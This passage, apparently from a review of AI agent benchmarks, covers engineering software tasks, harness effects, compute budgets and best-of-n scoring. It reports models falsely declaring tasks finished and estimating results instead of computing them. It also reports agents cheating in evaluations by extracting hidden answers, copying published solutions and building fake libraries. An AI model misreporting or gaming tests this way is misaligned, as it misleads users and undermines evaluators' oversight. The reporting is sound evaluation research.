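A simulation contains only the physics that someone put into it. The calculation for the wheeled robot left out friction in the gears, and without friction a ratio of 5 is enough to climb the slope. If real gears pass on only 70 percent of the torque, the robot needs a ratio of at least 6.6, and the design that passed will stall. Chip measurements have similar gaps. Bhadra's power estimate leaves out how often each part of a circuit switches on and off, which strongly affects how much power the part uses. Across his 60 reference circuits, the estimate correlated at about 0.90 with area, so it added little information beyond area.

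The tests also can't check a requirement that nobody wrote down. The robot's three requirements set no minimum mass, so a 100-gram robot could satisfy them, even though its motor alone would probably weigh more. SimuVerity's score doesn't measure whether an engineer can read the model. Experts looked at the 31 models from Opus 4.8's first run that scored 70 or more and found eight severely disordered, with overlapping blocks or connections that were hard to trace. The experts could tidy the layouts without changing how the models worked, but until someone does, another engineer will have trouble checking or modifying the models.

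A design that succeeds in simulation may still be impossible to make. A machine part may be strong enough but have a hole that no drill can reach, or it may fit only if every dimension is exact, which no factory can achieve. A grader can check for some of these problems if its makers add rules about tools and tolerances, but the rules cover only problems that somebody foresaw. Guo and colleagues say that qualified engineers must thoroughly check any AI-generated design before anyone uses it in a safety-critical system. For a physical product, that normally includes building and testing a prototype.

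## Can AI systems carry an engineering project through professional software?

An engineering project consists of many designs and files that have to be consistent. Suppose a company needs a plastic case for a circuit board. One engineer lays out the board in an electronics program and exports its outline and the positions and diameters of its mounting holes. Another models the case from these measurements, puts the board and case together in an assembly program and checks that nothing collides. A third plans the movements of the machine that will make the case. If the exported file gives the wrong diameter for a hole, the screws won't fit even if everyone after that works perfectly.

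An agent that runs a whole project therefore needs abilities that a single design task barely tests. It has to choose suitable programs, read requirements off a drawing, and notice its own mistakes before later work depends on them. It also has to manage handoffs, the points where one program's output becomes another's input.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities with 1,301 tasks in 26 programs. Most earlier benchmarks for engineering software cover only one program. CADWorld (2026), for example, has 200 tasks in design, simulation and manufacturing, all in the free design program FreeCAD.

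### The tasks in EngiWorld

The tasks come from six domains:

| Domain | Work | Some of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided design (CAD) | Modelling and drawing parts | AutoCAD, SolidWorks, FreeCAD |
| Computer-aided engineering (CAE) | Simulating stress, heat and flow | ANSYS, Abaqus, OpenFOAM |
| Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) | Planning the movements of machine tools | SolidCAM, FreeCAD Path |
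| Building information modelling (BIM) | Modelling buildings and their energy use | Revit, Archicad, OpenStudio |
| Electronic design automation (EDA) | Drawing circuits and laying out boards | KiCad, Altium Designer, OrCAD |
| Digital content creation (DCC) | Modelling 3D objects and scenes | Blender, ZBrush |

In 691 tasks the agent works at a command line, and in the other 610 it looks at screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. Experts found the tasks in user guides, forums and textbooks, built a reference solution for each, and decided what a submission must achieve. AI tools helped them standardise the instructions and write the grading programs.

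The grader reopens the submitted files and measures their contents. For example, it might check that a hole is clear by calculating how much material remains inside it, with a limit of 0.1 cubic millimetres. In most tasks, the agent scores 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. In tasks that ask for the best possible design, such as the lightest part, a design that breaks any constraint scores 0, and the rest score between 0 and 1 for quality. A model's EngiScore is its average score over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

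Gao and colleagues checked the graders on 96 reference solutions, which all passed after some repairs, and on 85 valid alternatives, which also passed. The graders rejected all 42 defective submissions in the published audit, but these were easy to reject because half were empty and the other half reported results without design files. The audit doesn't show how often a grader would accept a design with a subtle fault. Bhadra measured this for circuits by planting small errors.

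### What all-or-nothing scoring does

Requiring an agent to meet every criterion lowers its score sharply, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on Alibaba's programming tasks. Suppose a task has ten independent criteria and an agent meets each one 95 percent of the time. It will meet all ten in about 60 percent of its attempts (0.95¹⁰). With 18 criteria, it will meet them all in about 40 percent. To pass the ten-criterion task 95 percent of the time, it would have to meet each criterion about 99.5 percent of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, as Astra's did, so an agent usually passes more often than it would if the criteria were independent.

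The strict rule makes sense for a product that has to work. A case with one blocked screw hole is useless until someone clears the hole. But clearing it may take only a minute, and a score of zero doesn't distinguish this case from one with entirely the wrong shape.

### How the models did

Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of the tasks to limit the cost. They drew four or five from each combination of program, task type and way of working, so a rarely used program counts about as much as a common one. Each model tried each task once, with a step limit and a five-hour time limit.

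| Model | All tasks | Command line | Graphical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 48.6 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 35.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 37.2 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 48.3 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 31.5 | 1.0 |

With 306 tasks, the 95 percent interval around Opus 5's score runs from roughly 39 to 50. All seven models scored zero on the same 129 tasks and solved the same 30. Nobody has reported how human engineers do under the same limits. Few engineers know 26 programs, so a single person might also fail many of these tasks.

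Scores differ greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The last column below shows how much of their single-program score the models kept when the task required something more.

| Task type | Tasks run | Best model's score | Share of single-program score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in one named program | 175 | 50.3 | – |
| Build a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 68% |
| Optimize a design | 33 | 36.4 | 64% |
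| Choose the software | 28 | 25.0 | 30% |
| Coordinate several programs | 24 | 8.3 | 11% |
| Solve the problem by any route | 10 | 70.0 | – |

Opus 5 scored higher on tasks with drawings (66.7) than on ordinary single-program tasks (50.3) because the tasks with drawings happen to use programs that the models handle well, not because drawings help. Gao and colleagues therefore compared each type of task with single-program tasks for the same model, program and way of working. For example, a model that scores 75 on ordinary tasks in a program and 51 on tasks with drawings in that program keeps 68 percent of its score. This comparison removes the effect of the software, but the designs may also differ in difficulty.

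Agents have trouble with drawings partly because they must first find and open them. In a separate experiment with graphical software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.0 when it had to do this itself and 31.7 when the drawing came with the instructions. It solved 15 more tasks with the drawing supplied but failed five that it had previously solved. One of the five asked for a wall of 100 bricks, each a separate piece within one 3D object, a structure that an agent can get wrong even when it recognises the wall in the picture.

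Most optimization runs failed before the quality of their results mattered. Of 231 runs, 169 scored zero, 53 got partial credit and nine got full marks. Partial credit can also be misleading because it doesn't always reflect an improvement. In one task, Gemini 3.7 Flash was supposed to improve a surface and earned 0.804, but the original surface would have earned 0.880. In another, it improved a circuit board layout from 64.21 to 3.21 on the task's own measure, where lower is better, and earned 0.982.

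The models were weakest in manufacturing. None scored above 12.5 on the 16 CAM tasks, the equivalent of two successes, and two models scored zero. Sixteen tasks are too few to rank the models, but seven low scores are fairly good evidence that these systems could not yet plan machining reliably. Every model did best in digital content creation, which has more to do with films and games than with engineering, so the overall scores probably overstate the models' engineering ability.

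### Typing commands and clicking buttons

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about the same as Opus 5 at the command line (48.3 against 48.6), but it solved only three of 148 tasks in graphical software. GPT-5.6 Sol also matched Opus 5 at the command line, so Opus 5 leads overall because it uses the mouse and keyboard better.

Graphical work takes many more steps than command-line work. At the command line, an agent can write a script that draws a plate, drills 23 holes and saves the file. In graphical software, it has to find each menu on a screenshot, click, type a number and look again. Running out of steps accounted for 55 percent of failures in graphical software and 36 percent at the command line. Opus 5 also cost more to run in graphical software, about $29 per task compared with $9 at the command line.

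An engineering firm should therefore check whether its own programs accept scripts. A command-line test may be a reasonable guide to what an agent could do in programs that do, but it provides very little evidence about programs that engineers can only operate by clicking, as DeepSeek's two scores show.

### Why handoffs fail

Only six of the 168 runs that required several programs succeeded. All six used the command line, and they covered two of the 24 tasks.

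Gao and colleagues looked closely at four of the failures. Two happened when work moved from one program to another. In one, an agent had to draw a heat sink in AutoCAD, model it in SolidWorks and simulate its temperature in Abaqus. The drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into SolidWorks. The agent corrected the units, but the program crashed, and the error returned when the agent imported the drawing again. The agent then kept trying to simulate a stretched heat sink until it ran out of steps.

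The other handoff failure involved a circuit board and its case. The agent produced all 18 required files, but in a table of measurements it used the wrong heading for the column of hole diameters. The grading program couldn't find the diameters and stopped before it examined the case, though a person would probably have understood the table at once.

The remaining two failures happened inside a single program. One agent tried to edit some text and deleted the whole drawing. Another had to pull on the end of a metal part in a simulation. It applied a pressure of 11.111 newtons per square millimetre to a face measuring 30 by 3 millimetres, which comes to 1,000 newtons. The physics may have been right, but the grader failed the work because the task explicitly required the agent to enter the load as a force or a displacement.

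### The same designs without a prescribed route

Some of the tasks have two versions, which lets evaluators separate the design from the procedure. These tasks all involve a case or mount for a circuit board. One, for a board used to calibrate thermal cameras, requires a tray, a lid, four supports with screw holes, and two openings above the board's heaters.

In the prescribed version, the agent has to extract the board's measurements with KiCad, build the case in OpenSCAD, assemble it in FreeCAD and render it in Blender. It must hand in 18 files, including reports and a log of the programs it used. In the free version, it starts on a computer with no engineering software, installs the programs it chooses, and hands in one file containing the finished assembly.

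Gao and colleagues ran seven models on four tasks in two versions, one that prescribed the route and one that let the model choose it. None of the 28 runs with a prescribed route succeeded, compared with 13 of the 28 with a free choice. In the free-choice version, six models solved one task, four solved another, three solved a third, and none solved the fourth.

These results rule out the explanation that the models score low on coordination simply because they can't design the products. Gao and colleagues conclude that handoffs between programs are the main obstacle, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the prescribed version also requires far more paperwork. On the thermal camera mount, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed because its log was 478 bytes and the minimum was 500. Qwen3.8 Max ran out of steps before writing the log. The grader never checked the shape of either mount.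 When they could choose how to build the mount, both models made a valid one by writing scripts for FreeCAD.

A log that is 22 bytes too short does no harm, but the right column heading matters a great deal if a supplier's software reads the table, and a manufacturer may need records of how an engineer arrived at a design. So the prescribed version is a fair test of whether an agent can follow a firm's procedure exactly, but the free version is a better test of whether it can design the case. Neither measures how often an agent would transfer the data safely between programs if nobody asked for the other documents.

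The comparison also covers only four products of one kind, all of which suit a scripted design program. Letting a system choose its own route might help much less on a project that needs a specialist simulation in Abaqus.

### False reports of completion

When an agent fails, it can say so, run out of steps, or announce that it has finished. The two strongest models usually announced that they had finished, GPT-5.6 Sol in 87 percent of its failures and Opus 5 in 74 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 40 percent, but mainly because it ran out of steps more often.

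These percentages describe only the failures, but users also need to know how often the work is sound when an agent reports that it is finished. The published counts give a rough answer. GPT-5.6 Sol declared completion on 162 tasks where it scored zero, and it scored above zero on 119. Even if it declared completion on all 119, at least 58 percent of its declarations were false. For Opus 5, with 124 false declarations and 138 tasks above zero, the figure is at least 47 percent. Some of these declarations were false only because of a missing document or a wrong heading. Still, on tasks this hard, an agent's report that it had finished was about as likely to be false as true.

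Several of the faults would be hard to see in a picture. GPT-5.6 Sol left 3.70 cubic millimetres of material in a screw hole, about the volume of a cube 1.5 millimetres across. Gemini 3.7 Flash cut the channel from the wrong side of a microfluidic lid, a part that guides tiny amounts of liquid.

Letting agents view images of their work did not reliably help. On command-line tasks without a drawing, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 48.1 to 41.5 when it could view images, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 33.3 to 36.6. An image can show that a hole is missing, but the agent has to measure the model to tell whether the hole is deep enough. Design programs can make such measurements, so an agent could run many of the grader's checks itself before reporting that it is done.

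The agents also reported only 48 of the 1,506 failures that Gao and colleagues classified, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported none of its own. Reporting failure honestly would save money as well as prevent mistakes, because failed runs generally took far more steps than successful ones.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests longer jobs across a much wider range of professions. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released it in June with more than 250 experts, who contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including engineering, medicine, finance and film production. The organisers published about 150 tasks and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

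One engineering task concerns injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. The agent has to open a prepared project in the simulation program Moldex3D, enter the process settings, simulate how the plastic fills the mould, cools and warps, and report figures such as the pressure and the cycle time. The grader compares each figure with a hidden simulation result and allows an error of 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 navigated the program and submitted a file that looked complete, but it had estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from a finished simulation. It scored 0.476 out of 1, and an engineer who trusted the file could have chosen the wrong machine.

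In another task, the agent plans how a machine tool will cut a part from a block of metal. If the tool would collide with anything, the score is zero. Otherwise the grader simulates the cutting and compares 10,000 points on the surface with the intended shape. The share of points within 0.3 millimetres counts for 70 percent of the score and the share within 2 millimetres for 30 percent. A part with 80 percent of its points within 0.3 millimetres and all of them within 2 millimetres would score 0.86, which is not a full pass.

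The best system at release, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully passed 26.2 percent of tasks, according to Clauday's blog post *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). Sun and colleagues' revised paper puts the figure at 24.0 percent. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a programming benchmark, but passed only 23.3 percent of the 105 ALE tasks that an agent can attempt from a command line.

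Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 by cause and found that in about three-quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach. They attributed this to a lack of specialist knowledge, which led agents to write improvised scripts instead of using the program a professional would use. About a third of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, but most agents hardly used it. In EngiWorld, too, the models did better with scripts. A script can be a good shortcut for building a case, but it can't replace Moldex3D's simulation unless it does the same calculation.

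Scores have risen quickly since June. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, fully passing 45.9 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent. Snorkel AI, a data company, helped fund the benchmark.

Part of the rise comes from a change in the test. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks. On an earlier set of 147, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports pass rates of 38.2 percent for Opus 5.5 and 34.2 percent for Astra, so both did noticeably better on the new set. The fairest comparison with June's 24.0 percent is therefore 38.2 percent, still a large improvement in about five months. EngiWorld's results come from models older than these, and newer ones would probably score higher there too.

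It is hard to say how much higher, because ALE is a poor guide to engineering. Only 16 of its 122 tasks belong to that field, and Snorkel AI publishes no separate pass rate for them. ALE and EngiWorld also rank Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order. Kimi K3 led by 35.2 to 30.3 percent on ALE but trailed by 24.3 to 38.6 in EngiWorld. The two models ran in different harnesses on ALE, which may explain some of the reversal.

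Partial credit on ALE gives some idea of how close the failed attempts came. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4 percent, far above its pass rate. If every pass earned full marks, it averaged about 58 percent on the tasks it failed. A firm that gave it such tasks would often receive work that was more than half right, and an engineer would have to find the errors.

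## How far does a score depend on how the test is run?

The choice of harness may have helped Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam. An agent's score also depends on its budget (the time and computation it may use) and the rules for counting a success. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance through these choices.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves, and a model scores well if it needs few moves compared with human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two scores come from two harnesses.

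The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

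| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the Adapter than at the highest setting without it. The run with the better headline score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

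OpenAI had already explained the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. With the reasoning kept and compaction turned on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same effect.

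ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, while the Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer provides. Scores from the two are not comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the site's own coverage, points out that many news reports set Astra's 99.9 percent, from the Adapter harness, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, from the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

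These are reasoning games with fixed rules and definite goals, so neither score measures engineering skill, and other tests may not show a 37-point gap. But the same fault can affect any agent. An agent that spends several hundred steps designing a gearbox needs to remember why it rejected an earlier layout. If the harness discards that reasoning, the agent's failure is weak evidence about its knowledge of gears. Access to tools matters as much as memory. Claude Opus 4.8's score on ten Simulink tasks fell by nine-tenths when it could not run simulations.

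### Harness effects in programming tests

On programming benchmarks, the effect of the harness ranges from negligible to very large. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines SWE-bench's public leaderboard, where teams submit models in their own harnesses. Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst result was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. The harness may not explain all of these differences, because some teams worked harder than others. Even when a team resubmitted the same model and harness later, the results differed by a median of 5.4 points.

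A controlled experiment found smaller effects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, then ran three models in three harnesses on the 642 that remained. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95 percent of the tasks in every harness, so their scores had little room to differ. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in one harness and 32 in another. Kimi K3's harness mattered more for cost, since one used twice as many tokens per solved task as another. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which developers measure the text a model reads and writes.)

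A harness that retains little from earlier steps may also hurt performance less in programming than in ARC-AGI-3, because a coding agent's work stays in files it can reread, while a game-playing agent's plans may exist only in its reasoning.

The harness can change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, with 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of published research, but only 0.15 on a benchmark of web tasks, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.58. The paper recommends testing a model in several harnesses if the claim is about the model, and otherwise testing the combination of model and harness that someone plans to use. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standardised harness and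 55.4 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The second figure is the relevant one for a company that uses Claude Code, but a company that builds its own harness can't rely on either.

### Time and tokens

Most evaluators stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, steps or hours. Some agents that ran out of steps in EngiWorld might have finished with a higher limit.

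*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from larger token budgets, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from the usual 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points, though the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

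Token budgets can still matter in programming, despite the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Published tests on that benchmark have used from about half a million to 16 million tokens, which means many evaluators stop well before extra tokens stop helping. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two programming benchmarks by about 25 percent.

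A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person takes, and found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A model can therefore look incapable of long tasks because the evaluator stopped it too early. One recent model could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 40 minutes four times out of five with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about four hours at the same rate with 50 million. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

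*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave agents much more time. Its 134 tasks, in areas such as software, science and optimization, took experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents work for at least 12 hours, submit their work to a hidden grader as often as the rules allow, and use its feedback to improve. The table shows the average best score agents had reached after different lengths of time.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
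|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 leads at every time limit tested, but GPT-5.5 with 12 hours beats Opus 4.8 with four. Anyone who compared those two scores without knowing the time limits would wrongly pick GPT-5.5.

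The gains shrink as time goes on. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score after *t* hours closely follows the curve

score = *S* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^*b*)

where *S* is a ceiling, *m* is the time at which the model reaches half of it, and *b* sets how steeply the curve rises. A ceiling of 54.3, a halfway time of 50 minutes and a *b* of 1.06 reproduce Opus 4.8's figures to within about 0.3 points. On this curve, another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points. Single tasks are much less regular, with long stretches of no progress and sudden jumps, so the curve is no guide to whether one more night would rescue a particular project.

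### One long run or several short ones

A firm with a fixed budget can spend it on one long agent run or several short ones. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on engineering problems. In each of the benchmark's 47 tasks, the agent starts with a working design and tries to improve it. One task is to charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible. The agent begins with a constant current and can change it in stages. A simulator reports the charging time and rejects any design that breaks the limits on voltage, temperature and wear.

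On ten of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, a total of 256 steps. They divided the steps in five different ways and kept the best design from each division. A score of 1 is the best result from any arrangement they tried.

| Runs | Steps in each run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

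One long run did best, but the difference between one run and four is too small to matter, especially with only ten tasks and one model. Four parallel runs would also finish in about a quarter of the time. Sixteen runs did clearly worse, probably because each used its few steps to find the same easy improvements.

In a longer experiment on all 47 tasks, the chance of an improvement at step *t* fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. At that rate, a run of 256 steps produces only about 1.8 times as many improvements as a run of 16, and later improvements are smaller. Extra steps therefore add little after the first hundred or so.

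ByteDance Seed found a larger advantage for long runs. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, but 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and the evaluators kept the best. During the 12-hour run, the agent could build on what it had learned from earlier failures.

McFadyen and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. On SWE-Bench Pro, dividing the largest budget among ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success from 67.3 to 70.1 percent. But even a tenth of that budget was 3 million tokens, enough to finish many repairs, and a repair that passes its tests leaves nothing to improve. Separate attempts help more with work like this than with a design that an agent could keep refining. The newest models also gained less from separate attempts, and some did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one long attempt.

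### Picking the best attempt

All these comparisons use best-of-*n* scoring, which counts only the best of *n* attempts. When work either passes or fails, this is called pass@k. If each of five independent attempts has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent, but the user benefits only if they find the successful attempt.

Choosing the best battery design is easy because the simulator gives a charging time for each one, so the engineer runs them all and takes the fastest that stays within the limits. An engineer who receives five plausible reports on why a bridge is cracking has no such check. Choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 30 percent, and reading all five properly may take longer than writing one.

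Most real checks fall between these extremes. Suppose the user's check accepts every correct attempt but also one in five wrong ones. If the user makes five attempts and picks at random among those that pass, the result is correct 64 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a perfect check. More attempts can't raise the rate above 68 percent, because wrong answers pass along with right ones. On a harder task, where each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being correct, the limit is 21 percent. The value of extra attempts therefore depends on the quality of the check, and a poor check lowers the limit most on the tasks the model is least likely to get right.

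Evaluators can also use best-of-*n* scoring without calling it that. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and counted the task as solved if any of them was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, this produced scores averaging about 14 points higher than scoring only the first answer. The gain was 16 points when the harness reported to the model whether each answer was correct and about 13 when it did not. A programmer with a good set of tests can give an agent that kind of feedback, but the first-answer score is a closer guide for a client who has no tests and wants one finished repair.

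Repeating a whole test can have a similar effect. Chi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time on all 47 tasks under the same protocol, and its average rank among nine models improved from 5.68 to 3.54, moving it from the lower half of the table to first place. If a developer reruns a disappointing test and publishes only the better result, the published score is the best of two runs.

### When an agent breaks the rules

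An agent can also pass a task in a way the evaluator has forbidden. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, defined here as the length of software task the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

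The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This measures how long a task the model can complete while following the instructions, which is what a client wants to know. It may understate the model's skill, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly. Counting those runs as successes measures how long a task the model can get past the grader by any means, which is useful to anyone who has to secure a test.

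Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated is a way to estimate how it would do if it never cheated. This works only if those attempts were otherwise like the rest, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

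METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Each depends on whether METR detected all the cheating, and METR suspects that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. The highest figure is far outside the range the tests can measure, since, according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

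Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by blocking forbidden shortcuts in advance. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They then cut off all internet access except the connection to the model. Some agents that could no longer download a software library built a fake one outside the files they were supposed to submit. Their work passed in their own workspace but failed when the grader applied their patches to a clean copy of the program.

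### Scores that are too low or too high

Weak elicitation makes a model look worse than it is. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI later traced much of its next model's trouble to the harness, so the low score isn't safe evidence that such models can't learn an unfamiliar game. A failed test shows only that one combination of model, harness and budget failed. It becomes better evidence of inability if the evaluator raises the budget until the score stops rising, tries another harness, and reads the failed attempts to see what went wrong, though someone may still find a better method later.

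Tuning to the test causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, came with a harness that shows the model worked examples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that other researchers left this harness out of their analysis because they found that some of its examples overlapped with the test.

A developer can also overfit a test by accident. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a harness on 100 tasks, and every version would succeed half the time on average. If their results vary independently, the highest-scoring version will get about 59 percent, and the developer will probably choose it and report that score. On new tasks, the same version would score about 50 percent. One entrant in a public ARC-AGI-3 contest found that results on the visible games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score,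 according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026).

Good elicitation and tuning to the test can look alike because both raise the score by changing the harness, but only good elicitation makes changes that would also help with work outside the test. For example, keeping a model's reasoning between steps is useful in almost any long task, and OpenAI's customers can turn it on. Adding worked examples taken from the test is tuning, because a new job has no equivalent to them. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which can raise or lower its score.

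### What a report has to disclose

A reader can interpret a score only if the report describes the whole set-up. Dan and colleagues give most of these details for their comparison of harnesses, and the table shows them for one run.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning effort |
| Harness | mini-swe-agent 2.4.6, with a command line as its only tool and a limit of 30 seconds per command |
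| Memory | Up to 1 million tokens of context |
| Budget | 50 minutes per task, with no limit on steps |
| Attempts | One counts; an attempt that timed out or crashed without passing got one rerun, which replaced it |
| Rules | No internet access during the work |
| Grading | Hidden tests, all of which the reference solutions pass |
| Result | 97.5 percent of 642 tasks, with a standard error of about 0.6 points |
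| Cost | 2.6 million tokens per solved task |

The rerun slightly favours the model, but readers can allow for this if they know about it. A report should also list any attempts the evaluator excluded or reclassified, and state whether the developer had used the test tasks to train the model or adjust the harness. Dan and colleagues could not rule out training on the test tasks, because the public repairs are older than the models. If the score was still rising at the budget limit, the report should give results for several budgets.

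Readers also need to know who ran the test and who could change the report. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but the post should not count as formal oversight because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

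## When does a score justify the words "as good as an expert"?

Even a fully documented score can't show how a system compares with an expert unless experts have done the same tasks. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on those tasks under comparable conditions. Many benchmarks, including EngiWorld, lack one, so Claude Opus 5's score of 44.7 on EngiWorld could be well below or well above a typical engineer's.

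Low scores are just as hard to interpret. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores only 12 percent on professional tasks from fields such as chip design, hardware design and software engineering, but people might find these tasks hard too. Even accepted professional work doesn't always pass a second review. Maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 percent of the human repairs that their projects had once merged.

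### What a fair comparison requires

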